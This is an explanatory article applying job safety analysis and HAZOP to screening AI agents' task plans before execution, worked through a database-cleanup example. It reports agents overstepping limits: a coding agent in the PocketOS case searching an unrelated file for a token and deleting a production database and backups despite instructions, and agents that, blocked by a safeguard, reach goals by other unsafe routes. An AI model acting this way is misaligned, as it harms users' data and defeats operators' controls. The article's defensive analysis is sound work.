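# Using workplace hazard analysis to screen AI agents' task plans

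## Checking a job before it starts, and what an agent's plan looks like

Workplace hazard analysis means examining a job before it starts to find what could cause harm and decide what to do about it. Factories, refineries and building sites have done this for decades, mostly with a worksheet and a few people who know the work. Pre-execution screening applies the same idea to AI agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools or a robot. A person or a program checks the agent's task or plan before any of it runs, then allows it, refuses it or asks for more information. Agents delete files, move money and send email, and some of those actions can't be undone. Whether industry's methods can catch harmful actions in advance depends partly on the methods, partly on the people who have always used them, and partly on what an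 agent's plan contains.

### Hazards, risks and safeguards

A hazard is a source of possible harm. In a factory, the harm is usually to people. With agents, it can also be to data, money or systems, so a command that erases a disk is a hazard in the same sense as an unguarded blade. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A blade in a locked cabinet is still a hazard, but the risk is small.

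*Identifying Hazard Control Options*, a guide from OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, describes a bakery where a worker lifts 40-pound bags of flour off a pallet, one at a time, and empties them into a mixer. The lifting strains the worker's back, the worker breathes in flour dust, and the empty bags pile up on the floor, where someone can trip on them. OSHA asks for a description of each hazard that covers where it arises, whom or what it affects, what triggers it, what could result and what else contributes. The contributing factors are easy to skip. In the bakery, the bags are on the floor because the pallet is in front of the rubbish bin.

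A safeguard is anything that prevents a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm. Safety professionals usually call it a "control", and they rank the options in a hierarchy of controls. The version in NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the American research institute for occupational safety, has five levels, with the most effective first:

1. **Eliminate.** Remove the hazard at its source. A bakery that pipes its flour from a silo has no bags to lift.
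2. **Substitute.** Use something safer, as a printer does in replacing solvent-based inks with plant-based ones.
3. **Engineer.** Put a physical barrier or device between the hazard and the person, such as a lid on the mixer or an exhaust fan above it.
4. **Instruct.** Change how people work, through training, rest breaks or a rule that two people lift together. NIOSH's own name for this level is "administrative controls".
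5. **Protect.** Give the worker a respirator or gloves.

NIOSH ranks elimination, substitution and engineering controls above instructions and protective equipment because the first three work without much human effort, while the other two need workers and supervisors to keep doing the right thing every day. Elimination and substitution are also the hardest to add to an existing process, but may be the cheapest while the process is still being designed. OSHA's completed bakery form fits this pattern. Its controls for the dust are a lid, ventilation, a respirator and suitable clothing, with no elimination or substitution. An agent's plan that has not yet run is still at the design stage, so eliminating a hazard may only require deleting a line.

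### Three methods from industry

In a job safety analysis, analysts split a job into steps, list the hazards of each step and choose safeguards. American employers have used the method since at least the mid-twentieth century. Some OSHA standards now require it, and many employers use it voluntarily.

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, is a method for finding how a step or a part of a system could depart from what it is meant to do. A team takes each part in turn and applies fixed guide words, such as "no", "more" or "reverse", to look for harmful deviations. The method began at Imperial Chemical Industries, then a major British chemical company. In 1963, three people there spent three days a week for four months going through the design of a phenol plant. They first asked what alternatives the design had, and later changed the question to how it could deviate.

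A permit-to-work system controls who may start a job and on what terms. A named person authorises a defined job at a set place and time, under stated conditions. These often include isolation, which means cutting off energy, material or access so that the work cannot cause a release. The system is used for maintenance in chemical plants, nuclear plants and similar places. Ordinary instructions are enough for most jobs there, but a few, such as welding or entering a tank, need more care. One crew's job can also endanger another crew. For example, a crew grinding metal should not work next to a crew venting flammable gas, so somebody has to know about both jobs.

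### From a request to tool calls

An agent starts from a request in ordinary language. Its language model can only produce text, so the surrounding software gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. When the model outputs a well-formed request for one of those tools, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Each of these actions, such as running a command, sending an email or changing a record, is a tool call. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or something interrupts it.

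A task plan is the ordered list of steps an agent intends to take. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines it formally as a finite sequence π = (a₁, …, aₙ). Each action aᵢ comes from the agent's set of tools and is paired with a state sᵢ, the condition of the world just before that action. The state matters because the same action can be harmless or ruinous depending on when it happens. For example, restarting a shop's payment server disrupts far more sales at noon than at four in the morning.

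In practice, some agents write out a whole plan before they act. Others choose each tool call only after seeing the result of the last one, so at the start there is little to inspect beyond the request itself. Even a written plan may change if a step returns an error.

This leaves two places to put a check. One is between the model and its tools, where a program examines each call, with its real inputs, as it arrives. This check needs no plan, but it can miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. Exporting a customer list to a file is routine, and so is uploading a file to a public website, but exporting the list and then uploading it is a data breach. Order can also matter. Dantas and colleagues give the rule that authentication must come before data access, which no single action can satisfy or break.

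The other place for a check is before the first step, with the whole plan in view. In the survey's notation, this check tests whether π ⊨ φ, meaning that the plan π satisfies a safety rule φ. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen before or after something else, or must never happen. The check can catch the data breach before the agent takes either step. But it relies on predicted states, so if the plan is based on a wrong belief about the server, the check may well have the same error.

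Some evidence suggests that checking single actions is not enough. Dantas and colleagues report one study of household agents in which monitoring during execution cut unsafe actions by 65%, but such monitors can guarantee safety only over single steps or short sequences. In another study, of agents that carry out transactions, the safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in twenty correctly and without breaking a safety rule. The agents had found other unsafe ways to reach the same goal. This second result comes from a single study in a narrow domain, and the survey gives most of its main claims the lowest grade of certainty, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The mechanism is still plausible, because an agent blocked from one action still has the same goal. The survey ranks enforcing safety over whole plans among the most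 important open problems.

### How much agents now do unaided

By late 2026, an agent's plan can be long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes at a given success rate. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the strongest models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

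Agents' performance is uneven, though. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tried six models on the group's own work, and none met its standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

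METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI models with people who have little or no prior context, such as new hires or freelance contractors. This is a drawback for hazard analysis, because a new contractor at a refinery would be among the last people asked to foresee what might go wrong.

### A deletion during a routine task

On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing), a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers depend on. PocketOS is a small company whose software runs the bookings, payments and vehicle records of car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its task was in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.

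A day later, the company's founder, Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. During a routine task, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also be used to delete storage. The agent then sent Railway a single command, "volumeDelete", with the volume's identifier. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

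The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental desks to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the data and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Crane wrote the post while the data still seemed lost, but Railway recovered the data within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

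Railway agrees with Crane about the command but not about the token. Crane complains that Railway's tokens cannot be limited at all. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens did exist, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and that this token had the widest access possible. Abdelwahab adds that the programming interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately, whereas a person who deleted one through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to the programming interface.

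The volumeDelete call did the damage, and the earlier search for a token made it possible. Neither was part of the task PocketOS had set. A reviewer who approved "a routine task in staging" beforehand would have had no reason to object, because the agent added the deletion to its plan only after the mismatch. A check of the call alone would have covered only a valid token and a string of characters, with nothing to mark the volume as production. Catching the error required a check when the plan changed, informed by what the volume held.

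The case also fits the hierarchy of controls, in which instructions rank near the bottom. The agent had instructions to avoid destructive commands, both built into Cursor and in PocketOS's project rules. Crane draws the same conclusion about such instructions: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." At the point where the agent acted, there were no barriers that work regardless of the model's output, such as a token that cannot delete storage or a delay before deletion takes effect.

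PocketOS is the best documented of several such cases. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted data from a user's production database. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by separating development from production databases and adding a planning-only mode for the agent. In October 2026 an agent reportedly erased the final cut of a Swedish reality show's upcoming season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

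### A six-step plan

An invented case, less dramatic than these, gives all three methods the same job to work on. A company's database server is running out of disk space. An employee asks an agent to free some, and the agent comes back with a plan:

1. List the tables in the database by size.
2. Select the customer records that are older than seven years.
3. Copy those records to an archive.
4. Check the copy.
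5. Delete the originals.
6. Email the finance team to report what it has done.

Each line is a step and may take more than one tool call. Listing the tables takes a single query, while copying several million records could take hundreds of batched calls. The agent has working credentials for the database, the archive and the company's email, and it has not yet run any of the six steps.

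## Job safety analysis: listing the hazards of each step

Job safety analysis (JSA), also known as job hazard analysis, starts from a list of steps, and an agent's plan is already such a list. Heinrich, an American writer on industrial accidents, gave the method its name. The idea probably goes back to Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", which broke work into steps to make it more efficient. Heinrich used the same breakdown to look for ways people could get hurt. *Applications, Shortcomings, and New Advances of Job Safety Analysis (JSA)* (Ghasemi, Doosti-Irani and Aghaei, 2023) reviews 49 studies of the method. More of them cover construction than any other industry, followed by process industries such as oil and gas, and then healthcare.

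### The procedure

The analyst first chooses a job. SafetyWorks, a workplace safety programme in Maine, suggests prioritising jobs with many injuries or near misses, jobs that are new or have changed, and jobs in which one simple mistake could severely injure someone.

The analyst then watches somebody do the job and writes down each step in order. The University of Hawaii advises starting each step with a verb and watching several workers, because they may not all do the job the same way. The analyst has to judge how finely to split the job. Michigan State University's *Job Safety Analysis* recommends including only enough detail to describe each action, then going over the list with the worker.

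Next, the analyst works out what could go wrong at each step. OSHA's *Example Job Hazard Analysis Form* describes a metal shop worker who takes 15-pound castings out of a box and carries them to a grinding wheel, 20 to 30 times an hour. The worker could drop a casting on their foot. People who do a job every day may stop noticing hazards like this, so OSHA's *Resources on Job Hazard Analysis* suggests having workers swap jobs for a fresh look.

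Some analysts also rate each hazard, usually with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. Analysts have not agreed on a scale. In Ghasemi and colleagues' review, 14 of the 24 studies that rated risks used the researchers' own scales, so the same hazard may be rated "high" at one site and "medium" at another.

The analyst then chooses safeguards. For the castings, OSHA lists four: moving them beforehand to a table next to the grinder, wearing steel-toed shoes, wearing gloves with a better grip, and using a device to pick them up. Ideally the analyst works down the hierarchy of controls, but this seems to be rare in practice, or at least rarely written about. Ghasemi and colleagues found only three studies that mentioned the importance of the hierarchy.

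The crew reviews the analysis together in a pre-job briefing just before work starts. If conditions change, somebody has to revise the analysis and brief the crew again. Building sites change constantly, so crews there may need new analyses often.

### A worksheet for the database plan

The basic worksheet has three columns, for the steps, their hazards and the safeguards. Memarian, Brooks and Le (2022), in *Obstacles and Solutions to Implementing Job Hazard Analysis in Construction*, collected 30 sample worksheets from contractors and the internet. All 30 covered these three things, and only a fifth included a risk matrix. A completed worksheet for the agent's plan to free space on the database server might look like this:

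| Step | Hazards | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the tables by size | The query slows the live database. The agent connects to the wrong server. | Use a read-only account on a copy of the database. Confirm the server's name. |
| 2. Select customer records older than seven years | The selection includes active customers who joined long ago, or records that the company must keep for a lawsuit. | Define age by last activity. Exclude records under legal hold. Show a person the count and a sample. |
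| 3. Copy the records to an archive | The copy stops partway. It fills a disk that is already nearly full. More people can read the archive than the database. | Copy in batches. Put the archive on another disk. Give it the same access limits as the database. |
| 4. Check the copy | The agent counts the records but does not compare their contents. | Compare the contents with a separate program. Restore a sample. |
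| 5. Delete the originals | The agent deletes records that it never copied. The deletion also removes linked invoices. Nobody can undo it. | Delete only records that passed the check. Hold them for 30 days before erasing them for good. |
| 6. Email the finance team | The email contains customers' details or goes to the wrong people. It reports a success that did not happen. | Fix the list of recipients. Send only totals, taken from the database's own log. |

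The first column took no effort, since the agent had already written it. The other two need knowledge that isn't in the plan. For example, "older than seven years" could refer to the date a customer joined or the date of their last purchase. An employee who works with the database would know that it stores both. If the agent wrongly uses the join date, it archives long-standing customers who still buy from the company.

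Step 5 would probably get the highest rating on a risk matrix, because the loss could be large and permanent. Elimination is at the top of the hierarchy of controls, so the first question is whether the agent needs to delete customer records at all. A bigger disk may cost less than an hour of someone's work, and clearing out old log files might free as much space. Either would remove steps 2 to 5 and their hazards. If the records must be deleted, the 30-day hold is an engineering safeguard, though the company then waits 30 days for its disk space.

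### How many hazards people find

A worksheet helps only with hazards that somebody thinks of. Albert, Hallowell and other American researchers ran field experiments to measure how many hazards construction crews think of. The experiments covered 18 crews on two projects, according to *CII research shows potential for safety productivity gains*, a report in the construction magazine ENR.

The experiments used multiple-baseline testing. The researchers recorded the share of hazards that each crew identified over a period before any training, then trained the crews at different times and kept recording. If each crew improves just after its own training, the weather or the stage of the project is unlikely to be the reason.

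In *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition with High-Fidelity Augmented Virtuality* (2014), Albert, Hallowell and colleagues trained crews in a virtual environment, where they could practise finding hazards without risk and get immediate feedback. The crews identified 46% of hazards before the training and 77% after it. *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition and Communication with Energy-Based Cognitive Mnemonics* (2013), by Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner, describes an earlier experiment that combined better safety meetings with memory cues based on sources of energy, such as gravity, motion and electricity. Six crews identified 38% of hazards at the start and improved by 31%.

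Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner (2014), in *Experimental field testing of a real-time construction hazard identification and transmission technique*, gave another six crews the same kind of cues and a board on which to record hazards. These crews went from identifying 54% of hazards to 77% while planning the work. They found a further 6% once they were doing it, and still missed about one in six. A check that takes place only beforehand can therefore miss hazards that come to light during the work.

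Hazard identification seems to be better in written plans. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* (Carter and Smith, 2006) examined method statements, in which British contractors set out how they will do a job safely. The highest levels of hazard identification were 89.9% on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project and 66.5% on a project that combined railway and general construction. But at best, only 6.7% of the method statements included every hazard they should have.

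These percentages are not comparable with the crews' scores, because they use different baselines. The crews' scores are shares of the hazards in their immediate surroundings, according to *Strategies for improving hazard recognition*, a summary by the programme's sponsor, the Construction Industry Institute. Carter and Smith's percentages are shares of the hazards that a contractor should have identified from existing knowledge. If another crew digs a trench across the site one morning, a crew that overlooks it scores lower, but a method statement written the month before probably doesn't. Carter and Smith's percentages are also maximums, whereas the crews' are averages.

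Neither baseline can include hazards that nobody knew about, so the true share of hazards found is probably lower in both cases. An agent's plan is closer to a method statement than to a crew's briefing, since the agent writes it before seeing how the work unfolds. But construction firms have accident records going back generations, and there is much less "existing knowledge" about what agents do to databases.

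### Briefings, safeguards and later injuries

Crews can also name a hazard and then do nothing about it. In *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) studied whether good briefings are associated with better safeguards and fewer injuries. They recruited 31 utility and construction organisations in the United States and Canada. For three months in 2024, safety staff trained by the researchers attended pre-job briefings and scored them on 15 yes-or-no items. Several items match the JSA worksheet, such as whether the crew discussed the major steps, the hazards and a safeguard for each hazard. Others cover who was present, whether everyone contributed, and whether the crew planned for possible changes and discussed stopping work if something unexpected came up.

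The staff separately watched crews at work and scored their safeguards against high-energy hazards, which involve more than 1,500 joules. A suspended load is one example, and a fall from more than four feet is another. The score is a simple ratio:

safeguard score = high-energy hazards with a direct safeguard ÷ all high-energy hazards observed

A direct safeguard acts on the energy source, reduces the energy enough that serious injury is no longer the most likely result, and still works if someone makes an unrelated mistake. A solid barrier counts, but a warning sign does not. The companies averaged 62% for briefings and about 53% for safeguards, so nearly half of the high-energy hazards had no direct safeguard.

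The researchers compared these scores with injury records for the 18 months before the observations and the four months after. Each additional percentage point on the briefing score was associated with an increase of about half a point in the safeguard score. Each additional point on the safeguard score was associated with 3% fewer serious injuries and deaths in the following four months. Using their model, the researchers estimated that a company with 1,000 full-time workers would have about 2.5 serious injuries or deaths a year with a safeguard score of zero, and about 0.5 with a score of 50%.

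Companies with better briefings, however, had more serious injuries afterwards, by roughly 7% for each point. Bayona and colleagues suggest that companies with more formal briefings may also report injuries more consistently. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and if reporting differs that much between companies, the other comparisons are weaker too.

Companies with better scores already had fewer injuries in the 18 months before the observations. Each extra recordable injury per 200,000 hours, about a year's work for 100 people, was associated with a briefing score 3.6 points lower and a safeguard score 3.8 points lower. Good management could produce both the low injury rate and the good briefing, even if the briefing prevented nothing. The type of company matters too, since utilities scored well above contractors on both measures.

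The study also can't show that discussing a hazard led a crew to guard against it, because the briefings and the work that the staff observed did not have to belong to the same job. The small number of serious injuries adds to the doubt. The companies recorded 106 in 22 months, and only those in the last four months count as later injuries. Bayona and colleagues state that their results are correlations.

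If the finding about safeguards holds up, it is a reason to prefer barriers to discussion. For an agent, the closest thing to a direct safeguard is a barrier like those missing at PocketOS.

### Forms without thought

Many JSAs may have had little chance of changing the job. In Memarian and colleagues' sample, managers had filled in 83% of the documents beforehand and given them to crews to use. Another 10% were checklists for the crew to complete, and 7% were blank templates. The 83% figure is a poor estimate for building sites in general, because the sample is small and part of it came from the internet, where people may be more likely to post a completed example than an empty form.

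Memarian and colleagues heard about similar problems, however, when they interviewed 23 managers, supervisors and safety staff at 17 construction companies. Interviewees said that the people writing the documents often spent little time on site, so the contents could be out of date. Some documents specified "rubber insulated electrical gloves", while others required only proper protective equipment. Crews often "pencil whipped" the forms, completing them without taking in the contents. Frontline workers might have described the problem differently, but COVID-19 restrictions kept the researchers from interviewing any.

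Rae and Provan, two Australian safety researchers, distinguish safety work from the safety of work. Safety work is what an organisation does in the name of safety, such as holding meetings, filling in forms and carrying out audits. The safety of work is how safe the job itself is, and a company can do a great deal of safety work without improving it.

*What are the benefits of job safety analysis?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, discusses a 2019 study by Albrechtsen, Solberg and Svensli of Norwegian construction projects, which included 97 JSA forms. By the researchers' criteria, a job needs a JSA if the work is new, changed or especially risky, and 56% of the jobs did not need one. About half of the forms had been prepared before the meeting at which workers were supposed to contribute. On the podcast, Rae adds that people list safeguards they don't use and leave out others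 that they do use.

Companies may keep the forms anyway because a signed form offers protection from blame after an accident. *Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022), by Havinga, Shire and Rae, makes this argument about "Take 5" cards, short checklists that workers complete just before a task. Some companies enter completed cards in a prize draw. On a large infrastructure project, the researchers compared periods when the cards were compulsory, optional and banned. In interviews and observations, they found no sign that the cards improved planning, made workers more careful or taught them about hazards. Workers who defended the cards tended to think they helped other people at other times.

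Take 5 cards are more generic than a JSA, with the same questions for very different tasks, so the result does not apply directly to JSA. But it shows that a widespread safety practice can stay in use without evidence that it works. The case for JSA is stronger, particularly for unusual jobs that need coordination. Provan and Rae give the example of several cranes working close together, where crews have to agree on the day which areas to keep clear.

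Companies have tried several ways to stop people from filling in the forms without thinking. One firm in Memarian and colleagues' study replaced the form with a whiteboard at the worksite and had a different crew member lead the meeting each day. Others handed out cards with four or five steps for each dangerous condition, used pictures instead of text, or had safety representatives compare the documents with the site. These reports describe what companies did, without measurements of whether it worked. There is better evidence for the hazard board that Albert and colleagues tested, since crews who used it named more hazards.

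The most common complaint in Ghasemi and colleagues' review is that JSA is slow and tedious, and researchers have long tried to write software that drafts the worksheets. An agent could fill one in for its own plan within seconds. But a worksheet produced that quickly is weak evidence that anybody has thought about the plan. It would be complete, like most of the documents in Memarian and colleagues' sample, and a busy reviewer might well approve it the way crews sign theirs.

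### Hazards that belong to no single step

The worksheet for the database plan lists many hazards, including the ambiguous date, the unfinished copy, the permanent deletion and the misdirected email. An analyst can find each of these by looking at a single step. Other problems arise only from how the steps fit together.

Suppose the agent selects the wrong customers in step 2 but copies their records accurately. The check in step 4 succeeds, and step 5 deletes originals that the company still needs. The check detects only copying errors, but the worksheet has a sensible safeguard in both rows, so a reviewer could easily assume that step 4 also catches selection errors.

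A step-by-step analysis can also miss changes that happen between steps. Suppose a former customer gets in touch after the agent has checked the copy but before it deletes the original, and an employee updates the customer's address in the live database. The agent then deletes the only record that contains the new address, even though the copying, checking and deleting all went as planned.

Small risks also add up across steps, a problem Ghasemi and colleagues list among JSA's shortcomings. If each of the six steps independently has a 2% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. An analyst rating the steps separately might mark every one as low risk. The effect is larger for a step with many tool calls. With 300 batches and a 0.1% chance of an error in each, the chance of at least one error is about 26%. Steps that depend on each other need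 a more complicated calculation, because an early error can make later ones more or less likely.

A job safety analysis can also miss hazards from nearby work. On a building site, a crew's worksheet may leave out the crane that another crew is operating overhead. For the database plan, suppose the company's archive has a clean-up program that runs every Sunday and erases anything older than seven years. The agent moves the old records there on Friday, checks them and deletes the originals. By Monday there are no copies left. The clean-up program is harmless on its own and isn't in the agent's plan.

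Ghasemi and colleagues propose a longer, seven-step JSA in which the team identifies nearby activities before it lists the hazards. For an agent, those activities would include any use of the same data by scheduled programs, employees or other agents. The agent may be unable to discover these activities, so the company would have to supply the information.

The longer version also begins with a general list of hazards, drawn from past incidents, documents and discussion. In one approach from the review, analysts check each step against ten sources of energy, which are much like the memory cues in Albert and colleagues' experiments. A similar list for agents might include deletion, disclosure, payments, changes to access rights and heavy load on shared systems. Such a list helps people remember what they already know, but it can also narrow their attention. Ghasemi and colleagues point out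 that an energy-based analysis of nurses' work could miss violence from patients or visitors.

JSA also tends to leave out how to recover when something goes wrong. At PocketOS, an analyst listing the hazards of a routine task in staging would have had little reason to ask where the company kept its backups. The rule about revising a JSA when conditions change would have applied once the agent hit the credential mismatch, but only if something had made the agent stop.

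Finally, a worksheet lists the steps in their intended order, and Ghasemi and colleagues note that JSA does not identify the hazards of doing them out of order. One research group in the review tried to fix this by combining JSA with a Petri net, a diagram that shows which events have to occur before others can start. With an ordinary worksheet, an analyst could fill in all six rows for the database plan and never consider what happens if the agent starts deleting while the check is still running.

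## HAZOP: asking how each step could deviate

An agent might delete records before it has finished checking the copy, and somebody has to think about the order of the steps to catch this. A HAZOP team applies eleven guide words, including "before", to every step, so it considers the order even when nobody suspects a problem.

HAZOP grew out of trouble with new chemical plants. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) describes how ICI rapidly scaled up its plants in the early 1960s. One plant took about three years to reach full capacity, and the company abandoned another within six months of starting it up. ICI first tried the fully developed method in 1968, on a boiler plant.

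### How a study works

The international standard for HAZOP, IEC 61882 (*Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*, 2016), calls for specialists from several disciplines, a trained leader and preferably a recorder. Rausand's lecture slides, *HAZOP* (2005), add that the leader should have no responsibility for the process under study. They also list people defending their own designs as a pitfall.

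The team divides the system into parts small enough that it can state the intention of each one, meaning what should go in, what should happen to it and where it should go next. One part might be a pipe carrying cooling water from a pump to a reactor. The team then combines a guide word, such as "no", with a property of that part, such as "flow", to get a deviation, in this case "no flow".

Next, the team looks for causes. For "no flow", Rausand's examples include a blockage, a burst pipe and somebody isolating the pipe by mistake. The team works out the consequences (here, the reactor overheats) and notes any existing safeguards, such as a temperature alarm. If these seem too weak, it records an action and the person responsible for it. Then it moves on to the next guide word. The team mostly leaves finding the best solution to the designers, since the meeting's main purpose is to find problems.

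In a HAZOP, guide words supply the possible deviations for each step, and the team judges whether each could happen and what would follow. A job safety analysis goes straight from a step to its hazards, so the analyst has to think of each hazard without such prompts.

The standard has seven basic guide words and four more for time and order. Suppose an instruction at a chemical plant reads: "At ten o'clock, with the stirrer running, add 50 kilograms of dilute acid to the reactor."

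| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intention happens | Nobody adds the acid |
| More | Too much of something | 60 kilograms go in |
| Less | Too little of something | 40 kilograms go in |
| As well as | Something extra happens | Rust from the pipe goes in too |
| Part of | Only some of the intention happens | Water goes in without the acid |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | Liquid flows from the reactor into the acid tank |
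| Other than | Something else happens instead | The operator adds caustic soda |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | The acid goes in at nine |
| Late | Too late by the clock | The acid goes in at eleven |
| Before | Too soon in the sequence | The acid goes in before the stirrer starts |
| After | Too late in the sequence | The acid goes in after the next ingredient |

### Continuous plants and written procedures

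The ICI division that developed HAZOP specialised in large plants that run continuously. The parts of such a plant are pipes and vessels, and their properties are flows, pressures and temperatures that should stay roughly constant. The team works from a drawing, and the order of events matters mainly during startup and shutdown.

A procedure, by contrast, consists of steps that somebody carries out at particular moments and could skip, repeat or do in the wrong order. The effect of each step depends on the steps before it. Batch processes, which make a product one load at a time, follow such procedures. According to Crawley, teams in the 1980s tended to study batch processes as though they were continuous, and so sometimes missed what could happen. Crawley advises treating every step as a separate action, with guide words and properties that suit it.

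An agent's task plan is a procedure too, and the IEC standard allows HAZOP to be used on it. A step in a sequence can count as a part, and data and software can count as the material that part handles. Rausand also lists guide words for procedures, including "unclear", "step omitted", "incorrect information" and "interference effects from others". "Unclear" would apply to the phrase "older than seven years" in the database plan, which could refer to either of two dates.

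Tew and Bridges (2017), in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, prefer a much shorter list for procedures. Their team asks only what happens if somebody skips a step or does it wrong. They estimate that most process hazard analyses (the American term for HAZOPs and similar studies) address less than 10% of the hazards of start-up, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. They are consultants who sell the kind of study that would fill this gap, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure.

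Two refinery accidents support analysing the procedures for non-routine work, such as start-up. At an Ashland Oil refinery in Kentucky, operators were relighting a heater after a two-week maintenance shutdown without having checked that the firebox was free of gas, and the explosion killed a worker. The state regulator found that the company's hazard analysis had evaluated only normal operation. In 2010, a heat exchanger ruptured during start-up at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and seven people died. Four years earlier, reviewers had identified start-up as non-routine work but noted that existing procedures covered it adequately. Nobody had analysed those procedures. A reviewer makes the same mistake by approving an agent's task because the agent has written a plan, without analysing the plan.

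### Sixty-six questions about the database plan

Six steps and eleven guide words give 66 questions about the plan to free space on the database server. These six matter most:

| Step and guide word | Deviation and possible cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4, no | The agent skips the check because the checking tool times out. | Step 5 deletes records that may have no usable copy. | Block deletion until the check has passed. |
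| Step 5, before | The agent runs the check and the deletion at the same time to finish sooner. | The check finds errors after the originals have gone. | Use the same block. |
| Step 2, more | The agent selects more records than intended because its query leaves out a condition. | The copy is accurate, the check passes, and step 5 deletes active customers. | Stop if the count exceeds a limit set by a person. |
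| Step 5, other than | The agent deletes from the wrong server because two servers have similar names. | The company loses records that nobody copied. | Give the agent credentials for one server only. |
| Step 5, late | The agent waits until night to delete. | Changes that employees made after the check disappear. | Skip any record that has changed since the check. |
| Step 3, as well as | Another program also acts on the archive. | The weekly clean-up erases the only remaining copies. | Exempt these records from the clean-up. |

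"No", "before" and "late" make the team consider steps that don't happen or happen at the wrong time, which a job safety analysis can easily miss. The team has to follow a deviation through the rest of the plan because the harm may come later, as in the third row, where it comes only in step 5.

The last row depends most on who is on the team. "As well as" could refer to almost anything, and a team that doesn't know about the clean-up program will probably think of something else or move on. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, a 1990s survey of ten oil and gas companies, warn that some guide words are catch-alls like this and are hard to consider fully.

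Many of the other questions don't help find hazards. "Reverse" applied to step 1 means the agent lists the smallest tables first. "Reverse" applied to step 6 means the finance team emails the agent. "More" applied to step 4 means the agent checks the copy twice, which takes a few extra minutes. Some questions are also duplicates, since doing step 5 before step 4 is the same as doing step 4 after step 5.

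Crawley recalls that some leaders in the 1980s read out every combination, including meaningless ones, and that team members grew so used to this that they objected when a leader left one out. Under the 2016 standard, the leader will generally choose the relevant combinations in advance, according to *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) by Primatech, a process safety consultancy. Primatech thinks the team should still be able to suggest others. It can be hard to tell beforehand which questions are worth asking. For example, "early" applied to step 6 means that the email goes out too soon. This looks trivial, but a backup is lost if the finance team reads that the archive is complete and deletes its own spreadsheet of old customers.

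All 66 questions are about steps in the plan. According to the standard, a HAZOP can consider only the parts that appear in the design description, and it may miss activities that don't. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the storage volume without that step being in any plan, so a team would have had nothing to apply the guide words to. As a partial remedy, the standard suggests adding general prompts such as "access" and "maintenance", then finishing with a common-sense check against a list. "Access" might have led a team to ask what else the agent could reach from the staging environment. To answer, someone would have had to find the token in an unrelated file and know what it allowed.

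### Longer plans and pairs of deviations

A plan with n steps produces 11n questions if the team applies each of the 11 guide words once per step. Applying the words separately to the source, the action and the destination would triple that number.

Teams normally take one deviation at a time, but some accidents need two. Suppose the copy in step 3 stops partway. The check should detect this, so the company loses nothing. If the agent skips the check but the copy is complete, the company again loses nothing. If both happen, step 5 deletes records that exist nowhere else. A plan with Q single deviations has Q(Q − 1)/2 pairs:

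| Steps in the plan | Single deviations | Pairs of deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 66 | 2,145 |
| 20 | 220 | 24,090 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 604,450 |

Some pairs of deviations are impossible, such as skipping a step and also doing it late. The six-step plan still has 1,815 pairs after excluding every pair in which both deviations affect the same step.

If a team needs two minutes per question, the 66 questions take a little over two hours, which is about the longest session Rausand recommends. A 100-step plan would take about 37 hours, and reviewing its pairs would take roughly ten years of full-time work. A program could generate the questions almost instantly, but answering them still requires knowledge of the system.

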